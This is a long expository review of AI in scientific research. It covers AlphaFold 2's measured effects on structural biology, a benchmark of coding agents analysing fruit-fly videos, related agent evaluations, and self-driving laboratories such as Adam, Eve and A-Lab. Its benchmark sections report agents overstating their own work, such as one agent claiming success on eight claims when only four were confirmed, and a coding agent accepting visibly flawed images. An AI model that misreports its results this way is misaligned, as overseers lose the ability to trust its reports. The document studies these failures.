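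AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops considerably when its search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. It is also much lower for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, so it usually gives a single shape for proteins that have several in nature.

### Laboratories kept solving structures

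Hill and Stein found that the rate at which laboratories deposited protein structures stayed level or rose slightly after AlphaFold 2 was released in July 2021. The rate should have fallen if predictions could replace experiments. Their count covered 61,638 deposits between 2017 and early 2024, after they removed near-duplicates. The number of papers reporting such structures also held steady, even in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of the period, more than 60% of deposits used data that researchers had collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects. The average confidence score of the proteins they solved fell by only about one point, against a standard deviation of more than ten, so they hadn't turned to proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly either.

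One possible reason is that structural biologists prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, whether or not it is still useful. Hill and Stein think this is unlikely to be the only reason, because leading journals still publish the results. Experiments can also show things that predictions can't, such as the shape a protein takes when it binds to a particular drug or when its surroundings become more acidic.

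Biologists don't fully trust the predictions either. *What Was AlphaFold?*, an essay critical of AI companies by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, quotes a survey of structural biologists from a later version of Hill and Stein's study. Only 6% said they always or usually trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation, while 71% said they never did or usually did not.

Laboratories did change how they do the experiments. About three quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a protein into a crystal, send X-rays through it and record the pattern of scattered waves. The detector records the strength of each wave but not its phase (where its peaks fall), and researchers need both to calculate the structure. They usually solve this problem with molecular replacement, in which they take the known structure of a similar protein as a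 template and adjust it until it fits the data. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30% of their sequence.

Before 2021, that template nearly always came from an earlier experiment. AlphaFold 2 could supply one for proteins with no relative whose structure had been solved. Among crystal structures with no detectable similarity to any earlier one, the share that researchers solved by molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By early 2024, more than 50% of the molecular-replacement structures without a close enough relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% of those with such a relative.

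The total barely moved partly because about 87% of the structures in the sample already had a similar solved protein to start from, so the new templates mattered most for the other 13%. A template also speeds up only one step, near the end. Before that, a laboratory has to make the protein, purify it and usually grow a crystal, and most attempts fail during these earlier steps. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) gives the example of the Protein Structure Initiative, a large programme that ran from 2000 to 2017. Even with methods designed for high volume, fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected ended up as deposited structures.

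### More research on proteins without an earlier structure

Many biologists use protein structures but never solve one themselves. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for instance, wanted to know how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. It had found an essential protein on the egg, called Bouncer, but did not know how Bouncer recognised sperm. An AlphaFold prediction for Tmem81, a protein with no experimental structure and no known role in reproduction, led the team to propose that three sperm proteins join up to recognise Bouncer. Experiments confirmed the idea.

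To find out whether this was happening widely, Hill and Stein used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that an event affected with the change in a group that it hardly affected. If the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, the gap between their changes is the effect of the event. The affected group was 502,791 proteins that had no experimental structure before July 2021, for which the prediction added a lot of information. The comparison group was 43,855 proteins that already had one, for which it added little. All the proteins come from Swiss-Prot, a catalogue whose curators read the literature and link papers to the proteins they discuss. Hill and Stein left out papers that reported structures.

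By Hill and Stein's simplest measure, the yearly number of papers in 2022 to 2024 was about 61% of its pre-2022 level for proteins with an earlier structure and 71% for those without. Research on the second group therefore rose by 16% relative to the first (71/61 ≈ 1.16). The fall in both groups probably reflects the time that curators need to catch up with recent papers. Two other measures, which give less weight to papers about many proteins at once, put the relative rise at 22% and 25%. The effect grew over time and reached 35% to 40% in 2024.

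Proteins with an earlier structure started with 9 to 18 times as many papers as those without one, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers. The rates were similar from 2017 to 2020, which supports the assumption behind the method. The estimated rise shrinks to between 7% and 17% if a protein counts as already solved when any protein sharing 30% of its sequence has a structure.

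Citations are further evidence that AlphaFold was responsible. By 2024, papers about newly illuminated proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers about the comparison group did. However, only about 2% of all the protein papers cited the main AlphaFold papers, a small share compared with a relative rise of 35% or more. Either many biologists look up a prediction without citing it, as Hill and Stein suspect, or something else also drew researchers to these proteins.

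Many people hoped that drug research would benefit most. Hill and Stein used ChEMBL, a public database, to study one of its earliest stages, in which researchers test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no statistically significant increase in these tests for the newly illuminated proteins. The central estimate is a 2% rise, but its standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from a 22% fall to a 34% rise. A gain as large as the average one in basic research could therefore have gone undetected. ChEMBL also relies mostly on published work, and drug companies keep many of their tests private.

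If there really was no rise, the most likely reason is that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to make it worth testing drugs on. Researchers first need evidence from experiments in cells and animals that the protein matters in a disease. That evidence was often lacking for proteins whose shapes were newly predicted, because few people had studied them. Hill and Stein did find many more papers on these proteins' links to disease by 2024, so drug testing may follow later. They doubt that biologists had already worked out the shapes of all the good targets, because approved drugs act on only about 15% of the roughly 4,500 human proteins that drugs could plausibly target.

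### Why users gained while the total stayed flat

A study from the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, gives a more favourable picture of experimental work. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared researchers whose papers build on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists, before and after the first group adopted it. The adopters submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher. According to the lab's *Impacts of AI in Science*, it did the work on commission, with support from Google DeepMind, and kept full control of the method and the report.

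Google DeepMind's account of the result goes further than the study. In *AlphaFold*, a five-year retrospective, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) wrote that users submit over 40% more "novel experimental protein structures". This merges two findings. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that users submitted more structures and, separately, that those structures tended to be less like known ones, but they did not find that the number of novel structures rose by 40%. The less familiar structures also tended to have lower resolution, perhaps because they are harder to determine.

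For outcomes further from laboratory work, the results depend on whether the unit of study is the paper, the individual researcher or the whole laboratory. The table compares work that builds on AlphaFold 2 with structural biology in general.

| Outcome | Papers | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing disease-related research | No clear difference | 9.3% higher | 5.0% higher |
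| Being cited in clinical articles | About twice as likely | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Being cited in patents | 36.8% higher | 22.6% higher | 34.2% higher |

The patent figures look strong, but other recent advances in structural biology showed similar gains. Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, suggests that applications may take more than five years to appear, and that AlphaFold 2 covers only a small part of the work that leads to them.

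A 45% gain among users and Hill and Stein's flat total can both be right if users are a minority. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. If the tool had raised those researchers' output by 47%, then without it they would have produced about 14 of every 100 structures instead of 20.5. The total would have been about 93.5 instead of 100, so AlphaFold 2 would have raised it by about 7%. A rise of that size, spread over three years, would be easy to miss in a quarterly count that fluctuates anyway.

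The true effect may also be smaller than 45%, because researchers choose whether to use the tool. A laboratory that has just won a large grant may both try new software and solve more structures, and the grant's effect would then be wrongly attributed to the software. Hill and Stein cite a study by Zhengyi Yu which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched users with non-users who had similar publication records, fields and locations, but they acknowledge that users could still be more innovative or better resourced.

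Their definition of a user may also inflate the gain. A researcher counts as a user after citing AlphaFold 2, and researchers who publish a new structure have more occasion to cite it than those whose experiments failed that year. Hill and Stein's comparison avoids these problems because it sorts proteins by whether they had a structure before the release, which no researcher could change afterwards, but it can't be used to measure how much any individual laboratory gained.

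Less well-equipped laboratories may also benefit. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found in *AI-qualizing Science* that researchers at lower-ranked universities increased their share of publications in top journals.

### Did researchers move towards less-studied proteins?

A tool that learns from past research could draw scientists back to familiar proteins, where its predictions are best, or it could make unfamiliar proteins less risky to study. The evidence favours the second outcome for biologists who use structures in other research. Sun and colleagues used text-mining software to find which genes biomedical papers discuss. Among papers likely to use structural information, the share dealing with understudied human genes had been falling for years and levelled off after 2021. They put the relative increase at 29%. Because the share only levelled off, this must largely be a gain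 over the decline that would otherwise have continued. Hill and Stein reached a similar conclusion with different data and a different method.

The studies' results conflict for the laboratories that solve structures. Sun and colleagues grouped the proteins in the Protein Data Bank by similarity and called a structure novel if nobody had previously solved one from the same group. The share of structures that were novel fell by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold 2. It then stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated among proteins with high-confidence predictions and in papers that cited AlphaFold.

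Mohnen and Gans found nearly the opposite. They compared proteins by how much of the chain AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. For a protein with confident predictions along its whole length, they estimate that deposits of structures rose by 41%, and that follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and these proteins were more often close relatives of ones already solved. Laboratories produced more structures of known proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and fewer structures from new protein families.

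The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Sun and colleagues compare the whole field with its own past, so their result assumes that the earlier decline would otherwise have continued in a straight line. It could have slowed for reasons other than AlphaFold, although papers that did not cite AlphaFold showed no similar turn. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so they would miss any benefit that reached both. The teams also define novelty differently. A protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one can count as novel for Sun and colleagues, who group proteins at 70%, but Mohnen and Gans would place it close to existing knowledge. Laboratories could therefore have moved to proteins that were novel by the first definition but still similar to solved ones.

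That doesn't settle everything, because both teams looked at well-predicted proteins, and only Sun and colleagues saw more new ones there. The 41% figure is also hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's results. The total could have stayed flat if laboratories had shifted their effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, but then the average confidence score of solved proteins should have risen, and it fell slightly. Mohnen and Gans adjust for other differences between proteins, such as how much biologists already knew about them, but the average does not. Hill and Stein cite another 2026 study, by Qian, which compared proteins within narrow classes and found that structural biologists turned away from very well-predicted ones.

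The answer will affect later prediction models, which learn from the structures laboratories deposit now. Structures of known proteins in new shapes would help those models with one of AlphaFold 2's main weaknesses. But if Mohnen and Gans are right, the models will have fewer examples from unexplored protein families, and an individual laboratory has little reason to supply them, since most of the benefit would go to others.

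## Analysing a fruit-fly experiment from raw video to statistical test

Outlining cells and predicting protein shapes are single tasks, but most experiments need a chain of analyses in which each program works on the output of the one before. In June 2026, a team that included researchers from the Janelia Research Campus, the home of Cellpose, published a test of AI agents on one such chain. The agents analysed a fruit-fly experiment from raw video to statistical test, attempting each stage separately in some trials and the whole analysis in others. People had already chosen the question, bred the flies and filmed them.

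### The experiment and its seven stages

The experiment tests whether certain neurons affect how a fly walks. It uses optogenetics, in which researchers breed animals so that chosen neurons respond to light. Ten genetic lines of flies each have a different small set of light-sensitive neurons, and an eleventh group is the control. Each group has four videos, 44 in all, and each video shows about ten flies in a circular arena. The light comes on ten times per video, each time after a period when it is off.

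The analysis measures stance duration, the time a leg stays on the ground during a step. For each period of light, it takes the average stance duration and subtracts the average for the period just before. Four videos with ten periods each give 40 differences per line. A Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks, checks whether those 40 differ from the control group's 40. Stance duration gets shorter as flies walk faster, so the analysis tests slow and fast walking separately.

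Getting from video to these numbers takes seven stages.

| Stage | What the program has to do | What the agents had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Find each fly in each frame, with its position, direction and size, and keep track of which fly is which | Raw video |
| Registration | Find the edge of the arena, convert pixels to millimetres and repair gaps in the tracks | The tracks, the video and the arena's true radius |
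| Keypoint tracking | Locate 21 points on a fly's body, including the tips of its six legs | Labelled images and a target error |
| Feature computation | Calculate 16 quantities, such as speed and rate of turning | The equations |
| Behaviour classification | Decide in which frames a fly is walking | Labelled examples and the measure of accuracy |
| Gait segmentation | Decide whether each leg of a walking fly is on the ground or in the air | A few labelled examples and a formula for the error |
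| Statistical comparison | Run the tests for every line | The name of the test and the definition of a sample |

The agents had to submit programs or trained models that would work on new data, so they could not correct results by hand. For most stages, they developed these on three of the 44 videos or three of the 11 groups, and the team then ran them on the full set. The agents had up to six hours for a single stage and 24 hours for the whole analysis.

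### How the team set the pass marks

The team wanted an agent's work to be as good as the scientist's, and set a separate rule for each stage because different errors matter at each one. In body tracking, the agent's program had to do at least as well as Ctrax, an established fly tracker, on a measure that combines errors in finding flies with errors in telling them apart. In keypoint tracking, the average error could be up to 1.5 times that of the scientists' software. The walking classifier had to reach 95% of the existing classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to walking and non-walking frames. Most computed features could be off by no more than 1% of that feature's standard deviation.

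The final stage had the strictest rule. A program had to give 60 yes-or-no answers, one for each combination of ten lines, two walking speeds and three significance thresholds, and it passed only if all of them were right. The team also accepted an answer if its p-value was within 10% of the correct one, so that a tiny difference near a threshold would not count as a mistake.

Writing these rules took several rounds, partly because the agents' failures exposed mistakes in the reference answers. When agents kept failing registration on the same videos, the researchers checked and found that the reference had flipped coordinates. They also found a bug in the reference code for angles, and errors in the scientists' feature definitions that several rounds of peer review had missed. They relaxed other rules that were stricter than the science required. People who knew the experiment had to do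 this work, because an automatic score could not have distinguished the agents' mistakes from the scientists'.

The verdicts were not especially sensitive to the final tolerances. Doubling the tolerances left the verdict unchanged in 92% of the 96 trials, and halving them left it unchanged in 88%.

### Results for single stages and for the whole analysis

The coding agents Claude Code (from Anthropic, running Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (from OpenAI, running GPT-5.4) each attempted every task in both kinds of test three times. The table shows the number of passes. Its columns for the whole analysis come from trials in which the instructions listed all the stages.

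| Stage | Claude Code, stage alone | Claude Code, whole analysis | Codex, stage alone | Codex, whole analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Registration | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Keypoint tracking | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Feature computation | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Behaviour classification | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
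| Gait segmentation | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Statistical comparison | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The two agents together passed 26 of 42 attempts at single stages, but only 6 of 42 when the same stages were part of the whole job. Even those six include some help, because the team could not score feature computation or gait segmentation on wrongly tracked flies and so first replaced the agents' tracks with correct ones for those two stages.

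The team also ran both models on the single stages in another agent framework, Terminus-2, which brought the total to 12 trials per stage. Behaviour classification passed in 11 of the 12, feature computation in 10, keypoint tracking in 9, registration and statistical comparison in 8 each, gait segmentation in 2 and body tracking in none.

Most of the failures in gait segmentation were near misses, and eight of the 12 trials would have passed with the tolerance doubled. Body tracking was far from passing. Its score is the error of the established tracker divided by the error of the agent's program, and the averages ranged from 0.005 to 0.044. At a score of 0.02, the agent's program has about fifty times the error of the established tracker.

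None of the 12 attempts at the whole analysis passed the final test. Six had instructions describing every stage, and the other six had only the question, the data and the required answer format. Claude Code got 47% of the fly lines right on average with either set of instructions. Codex got 30% right with the detailed instructions and 23% with the short ones.

Those percentages overstate the programs' ability, because a program that finds nothing is still right about every line in which the light has no effect. Across the 12 attempts, the programs identified only one of 48 real effects. Those 48 effects work out at four lines per attempt, so a program that always answered "no effect" would have got the other six lines right and scored 60%, better than either agent's average.

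### Inserting correct inputs

A wrong answer in the final statistical test could come from faulty code or faulty input data. To find out which, the team ran an oracle test, in which they kept the programs the agents had written for the whole analysis, replaced the output of earlier stages with correct data, and reran the later stages.

Supplying correct body tracks barely changed the final result, even though body tracking comes first and had failed every time. Claude Code's share of correct lines rose from 47% to 53% and Codex's from 30% to 33%, and no trial passed. Body tracks show where a fly is, but not when its feet touch the ground. The foot positions still came from the agents' own keypoint models, of which five out of six had failed, and then went through gait programs that had all failed.

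The team then inserted correct data at every stage before the statistics. Claude Code passed two of three trials, with 93% of lines right, and Codex passed one of three, with 83% right. Most of the errors had therefore arisen in several places before the final stage.

In the single-stage trials, where the statistics were its only task, Claude Code passed three times out of three, so the statistical code it wrote as part of the whole job was probably a little worse. Codex got 73% of lines right in the single-stage trials, slightly less than in the oracle test. With three trials each, that difference is within the noise, and the team attributes Codex's failure at the end of the pipeline to bad inputs alone.

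### Working without a score

The agents improved their work steadily when they had a target score. In keypoint tracking, they could test each model on labelled images and compare its error with the target. Every trial with more than one version ended with a better version than it started with, and in nine of 11 the agent submitted the best version it had produced. Several of the keypoint models and walking classifiers matched or beat the scientists' software.

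In body tracking, the agents had no labelled examples and had to judge for themselves whether a result was good. In six of the eight trials with more than one version, the submitted version was worse than an earlier one, and in four of those it was worse than the first.

A scientist in this position would draw the computed tracks over the video to check them. The agents often tried this too, but rarely drew the right conclusion. In one trial, Codex was rotating pictures of flies so that they all pointed the same way, and a bug in its code left them visibly crooked. It looked at a picture, decided that the wings were throwing off the measurement, and changed how it picked out the body. The next picture was just as crooked, but Codex called the result acceptable and went on to train a model on it. The team sorted such episodes by outcome, and in every task where agents looked at images, misreadings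 and other failures outnumbered improvements.

The lack of a score can't explain all the results. Body tracking may be harder than keypoint tracking, and gait segmentation mostly failed even though it came with an error formula. The agents understood the anatomy in gait segmentation, where ten of the 12 programs measured leg movements relative to the fly's own body. Feature computation mostly passed even though the agents had no score to check against. Its equations specified exactly what to calculate, so the agents had little to judge.

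FlowBench, which tested 23 models on planning biological data analyses, showed a similar contrast, as its co-author acribbs describes in *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* Most models scored at or near 100% when the request named the software to use, but every model scored between 44% and 57% when the request gave only the biological goal and the data.

### Simpler work on a bigger job

The two agents passed all six trials of keypoint tracking when it was their only task, but one of six when it was part of the whole analysis. This is the clearest evidence that the size of the job affected the quality of the work. Tracking doesn't depend on earlier stages, because the agents train the model on the same human-labelled images in both settings.

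Part of the reason was that the agents were careless about format. In the detailed whole-analysis trials, they did not follow the packaging instructions for nearly half of the keypoint and walking models they submitted, so the team could not evaluate those models. The agents made no such errors in the single-stage trials, although they had the same information there.

The methods were also simpler. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for fewer passes through the images. Codex stopped using data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images so that the model performs better on new ones), which it had used in every single-stage trial. The walking classifiers left out the calculations over neighbouring frames that every single-stage version had included.

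A shortage of time doesn't explain these shortcuts. Claude Code took an average of about eight hours in total when it did the seven stages separately, but an average of five on the whole analysis, out of 24 allowed. Codex took 2.4 hours on the separate stages and about one on the whole analysis. The agents did sometimes think they were short of time. In four cases an agent mistook the combined running time of many processors for elapsed time and stopped its training early. One agent believed a job had been running for more than seven hours when it had started the job 11 minutes earlier.

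Agents given the short instructions merged or replaced most of the middle stages, and the trial that merged the most got only one line in ten right. But agents given the full list of stages did no better in the final test, so working out which stages to include was not the main obstacle either. The team suspects that the agents had trouble managing a long task and finding details again in a long record of their own work, though it did not test this directly.

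### Newer models and other analyses

The study covers one analysis of one kind of experiment, and three trials are too few to establish a success rate. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would pass all three about one time in five. Both models are out of date. Later studies have used newer models to compare performance on parts of an analysis with performance on the whole, but none repeats the fly experiment.

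The study closest in subject to the fly study is *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026), which tested whether Claude Code and Codex could convert data from eight published mouse-brain experiments into a common format. The agents received the papers, data and code from those experiments. Branson also worked on the fly study, so the two studies are not fully independent. Using the same models as in the fly study, the agents produced a usable file in all 48 runs, but only 11 runs passed every automatic check.

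Some of those checks rejected defensible choices, and others missed serious errors. In one run, Claude Code averaged brain activity over such long intervals that much of its timing disappeared, yet a program that predicts behaviour from brain activity scored higher on the result than on the correct data. Two people therefore also rated 1,236 separate decisions. The first rater found fault with 159 of them, or 13%. Each run involved about 26 decisions, so few runs were free of mistakes.

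Zhang and Branson then tried Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 and rewrote the instructions based on the earlier mistakes. Both changes helped. The best combination, Opus 5 with the new instructions, averaged 91% on the separate decisions, but some of its runs still contained errors.

Agents also graded the conversions, a task relevant to the fly agents' trouble judging their own work. Without a correct solution for comparison, Claude caught 28% of the mistakes the first human rater found. Codex caught 56%, about as many as the second human rater, but raised more than two false alarms for each real mistake. Given the correct solution, which a laboratory would not have for new data, the agents caught 72% and 86%, but still raised many false alarms.

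*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison similar to the fly study's, but over more of the research process, from reviewing the literature to writing a paper. The main task was to predict an animal's or a person's movements from brain recordings, as a published study had done. The agent started each stage from material derived from that study in one set of runs, and from its own earlier output in the other.

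The three agents tested both ways ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. All did better with the supplied material, by 12 to 21 points out of 100 overall and by 19 to 31 points in carrying out the experiments. These runs changed both the quality of the inputs and the size of the job, so they don't separate inherited errors from careless work. The fly study did separate them, by keeping the agents' code and changing only the data. Another limitation is that AI judges gave the scores.

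A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, took only the full-length version and had the highest overall score, 71. It scored 88 for designing the method but 51 for the quality of its results. In its first run, it reported success on eight of the ten claims the project had to establish, and the judge confirmed four. Jiang and colleagues also tested four systems that add research-specific software to GPT-5.5. All four scored lower than Codex running GPT-5.5 without the additions.

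An agent's conclusions can agree with its own results and still be wrong. In *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a test of open-ended scientific analysis, GPT-5.6 on a low setting scored 98% for drawing conclusions that matched its results but 47% for getting those results right. Kimi K3 produced a working analysis in 79% of cases and met the strictest standard for the whole chain of analysis in 1%.

The original mistake may be very small. In *PRBench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce published physics papers, one calculation had the right overall structure but was missing a factor of *i*, the square root of minus one. The program therefore returned no usable numbers, which at least made the failure obvious.

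Errors are harder to notice when the numbers remain plausible. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines automated meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies to estimate an overall effect. A program can copy a number correctly from a paper but take it from the wrong group of patients or the wrong point in time. Xie and colleagues traced such mismatches through the saved files of three systems and found that they changed the data used in the statistics and carried through to the final report. Their own system labels each number with its study, comparison, patient group, outcome, time point and place in the source, so that a person can check it at any later stage.

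## Laboratories where AI chooses the experiments

The agents in the fruit-fly study analysed videos that people had already filmed. In some laboratories, software also chooses the next experiment, and in a few, robots carry it out. King calls a laboratory "self-driving" if it selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined area. He reserves "AI Scientist" for systems that also form hypotheses and revise them based on the results.

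Laboratories divide the work between people and machines in different ways. The robot scientists Adam and Eve form hypotheses and run the experiments to test them. People give A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, a list of materials, and it tries to make them. Robin and Google's Co-Scientist are groups of language-model agents that propose ideas for people to test.

| System | Choosing the question | Handling the materials | Judging the result | Outcome |
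|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (2009) | People | Robots | Software, with some checks by people | Confirmed 12 of 20 hypotheses about yeast genes |
| Rebuilt Eve (2026) | People set the scope, software picked the hypotheses | Robots, with some help from people | Software | Found 3 of 9 predicted effects on yeast growth |
| A-Lab (2023) | People | Robots | Software, then people after publication | Made 36 of 57 compounds, not necessarily new ones |
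| Robin (2025) | People chose the disease, Robin the hypothesis | People | Robin | Found a drug that affects eye cells in culture |
| Co-Scientist (2025) | People | People | People | Suggested drugs that affect cells and organoids in culture |

### Adam and the missing yeast genes

Biologists knew that yeast had certain enzymes but not which genes coded for them. Adam's job was to find those genes. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010), Adam's software looked up genes that code for the same enzyme in other species, then searched yeast for genes with a similar sequence. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene codes for that enzyme.

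To test a hypothesis, Adam used a strain of yeast that lacked the suspected gene. If the gene makes the enzyme, certain nutrients should affect that strain's growth differently from that of normal yeast. Robots mixed the strains and nutrients and measured how cloudy each culture became, as a proxy for growth. Software then compared the growth curves. Adam could set up to 1,000 experiments running a day, and each typically lasted four days.

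Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. People verified three of those 12 with manual experiments and found support for another six in the scientific literature.

Adam also reached one conclusion that its makers consider incorrect. It inferred that the gene YIL033C codes for the enzyme glutaminase, because the strain without the gene grew as that hypothesis predicted. But YIL033C codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth. Adam's software could not consider this alternative because its model of yeast did not include this kind of regulation. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that people had built the model, the tests and the range of possible hypotheses.

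### One cycle of the rebuilt Eve

Eve began as a robot for early drug discovery. Its most significant finding, according to *Genesis* (2024), was that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including drug-resistant ones. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) reports the yeast experiments that Chalmers publicised in September, which used the rebuilt Eve.

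One of Eve's experiments concerned caffeine, which slows the growth of yeast. A program first searched a database of about 60,000 facts, such as which strains resist which chemicals, and found 735 patterns. Another program compared these patterns with existing measurements of the amino acids inside thousands of yeast strains, each missing one gene, and produced 1,933 hypotheses. One was that cells with less of the amino acid arginine are more resistant to caffeine. Eve tested the reverse by adding arginine to see whether caffeine did more harm.

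Language-model agents planned the experiment. One wrote several versions of a plan, and another chose the best. After a person checked that the plan was safe, a third agent turned it into a file that laboratory software could read. The software also chose a control, alanine, an amino acid that its model did not link to caffeine resistance.

Robots then filled the wells of a plate with yeast, caffeine and amino acids, grew the yeast for 20 hours and measured its growth. They also prepared the yeast cells for a mass spectrometer, which showed whether the added arginine had entered the cells.

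The results agreed with the hypothesis. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone reduced it by 2.5% for each millimolar increase in its concentration. Together they reduced growth by 19% per millimolar beyond their separate effects. If that reduction compounds, it comes to about 65% at five millimolar. Alanine also made caffeine more harmful, but only by 31.6% at that concentration. Arginine levels inside the cells rose, as expected.

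Eve's results can also lead to a new hypothesis. In an experiment with formic acid, a program ranked the substances inside yeast cells by how well they predicted growth. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked substance that the laboratory had in stock, so the next experiment tested it. It partly protected the yeast from the acid, improving growth by 7% per millimolar. The size of this effect is hard to interpret because both chemicals are highly toxic to yeast on their own.

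### Three predicted effects out of nine

Brunnsåker and colleagues assessed nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data that Eve had already collected. The predicted effect on growth appeared for three of the nine. Arginine made caffeine more harmful, glutamate made spermine more harmful, and aminoadipate protected against formic acid.

Each hypothesis also predicted that the added substance would build up inside the cells, but of these three only arginine clearly did. Glutamate levels showed no clear change, and aminoadipate levels fell. The explanations behind the glutamate and aminoadipate hypotheses may therefore be wrong, even though their predictions about growth were right.

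Three of the other hypotheses got the direction of the effect wrong. For example, lysine protected yeast from high concentrations of sugar, but the software had predicted the opposite. Tests of the last three found no clear effect. The software therefore predicted the direction correctly in three of the six cases with a clear effect. Guessing would do as well on average, but six cases are too few to measure the software's accuracy.

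Finding an effect at all may not have been difficult either. In all seven experiments before the one on aminoadipate, the control amino acid had a statistically significant effect on the stressed yeast, although the software's model gave no reason to expect one. Amino acids seem to change how yeast copes with stress quite often, so an interaction between two chemicals is weak evidence that the software chose them well.

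The findings appear to be new. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe the interaction between arginine and caffeine as previously uncharacterised and say they are the first to show that aminoadipate protects yeast from formic acid. They call the hypotheses simple. When they tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes confused the direction of an effect. The models were 2024 versions of GPT-4o, so newer ones might do better.

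The team says people contributed no ideas beyond defining the scope and limits of the work. King says in Wik's article that people are still essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the wider significance of the results.

### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A-Lab makes inorganic powders, the kind of material used in batteries and ceramics. It belongs to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley. In 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

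The team took its targets from the Materials Project, an open database of known and predicted materials, and cross-checked them against predictions from Google DeepMind. DeepMind's GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals by estimating which arrangements of atoms would be stable, but it did not make any of them. A-Lab offered a faster way to test whether such predicted materials could be made as powders.

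For each target material, a machine-learning model suggested up to five sets of ingredients, based on published recipes for similar materials, and another model suggested a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up half of the product or less, a planning program used the results to propose another recipe.

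A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and 37% of them produced their target. Of the 41 compounds it reported, 35 came from the recipes based on the literature, and only six depended on the closed loop.

### How the software read X-ray patterns

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms that scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles. A detector records this scattering as a series of peaks. The angles of the peaks depend on the size and symmetry of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms are where in it. A powder can contain several compounds, whose peaks may overlap, so someone has to work out which combination produced the pattern.

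A-Lab used two machine-learning models, trained on the structures of known compounds, to suggest which compounds were present in the powder. Because nobody had measured diffraction patterns for the target compounds, the team simulated them from the predicted structures. A program then checked the models' suggestion by Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern the suggested compounds would produce and adjusts their amounts and structural details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. This gave an estimate of the target's share of the powder by weight.

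Reading an X-ray diffraction pattern is a bounded task with a clear input and output. But A-Lab had no ground truth for its target materials, because the only available reference patterns came from the predictions it was supposed to test.

### The case against the new materials

Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, began pointing out diffraction patterns that did not match the structures A-Lab had assigned to them. He and colleagues later examined 43 compounds, including two that the Berkeley team had made by regrinding failed samples by hand and reheating them. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that none of the 43 was new.

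In seven of the 43 samples, the target made up less than half of the powder. The critics found at least one problem with 35 of the remaining 36:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
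| The compound was already in the standard database of known structures | 3 |

The most common problem is that the predicted structures give every element its own set of positions. In many real crystals, two elements share a set of positions at random, which chemists call disorder. The Materials Project contains no compounds with this kind of disorder. An ordered version of a known disordered material can therefore look like a new compound in the database, even if the furnace produces the known one.

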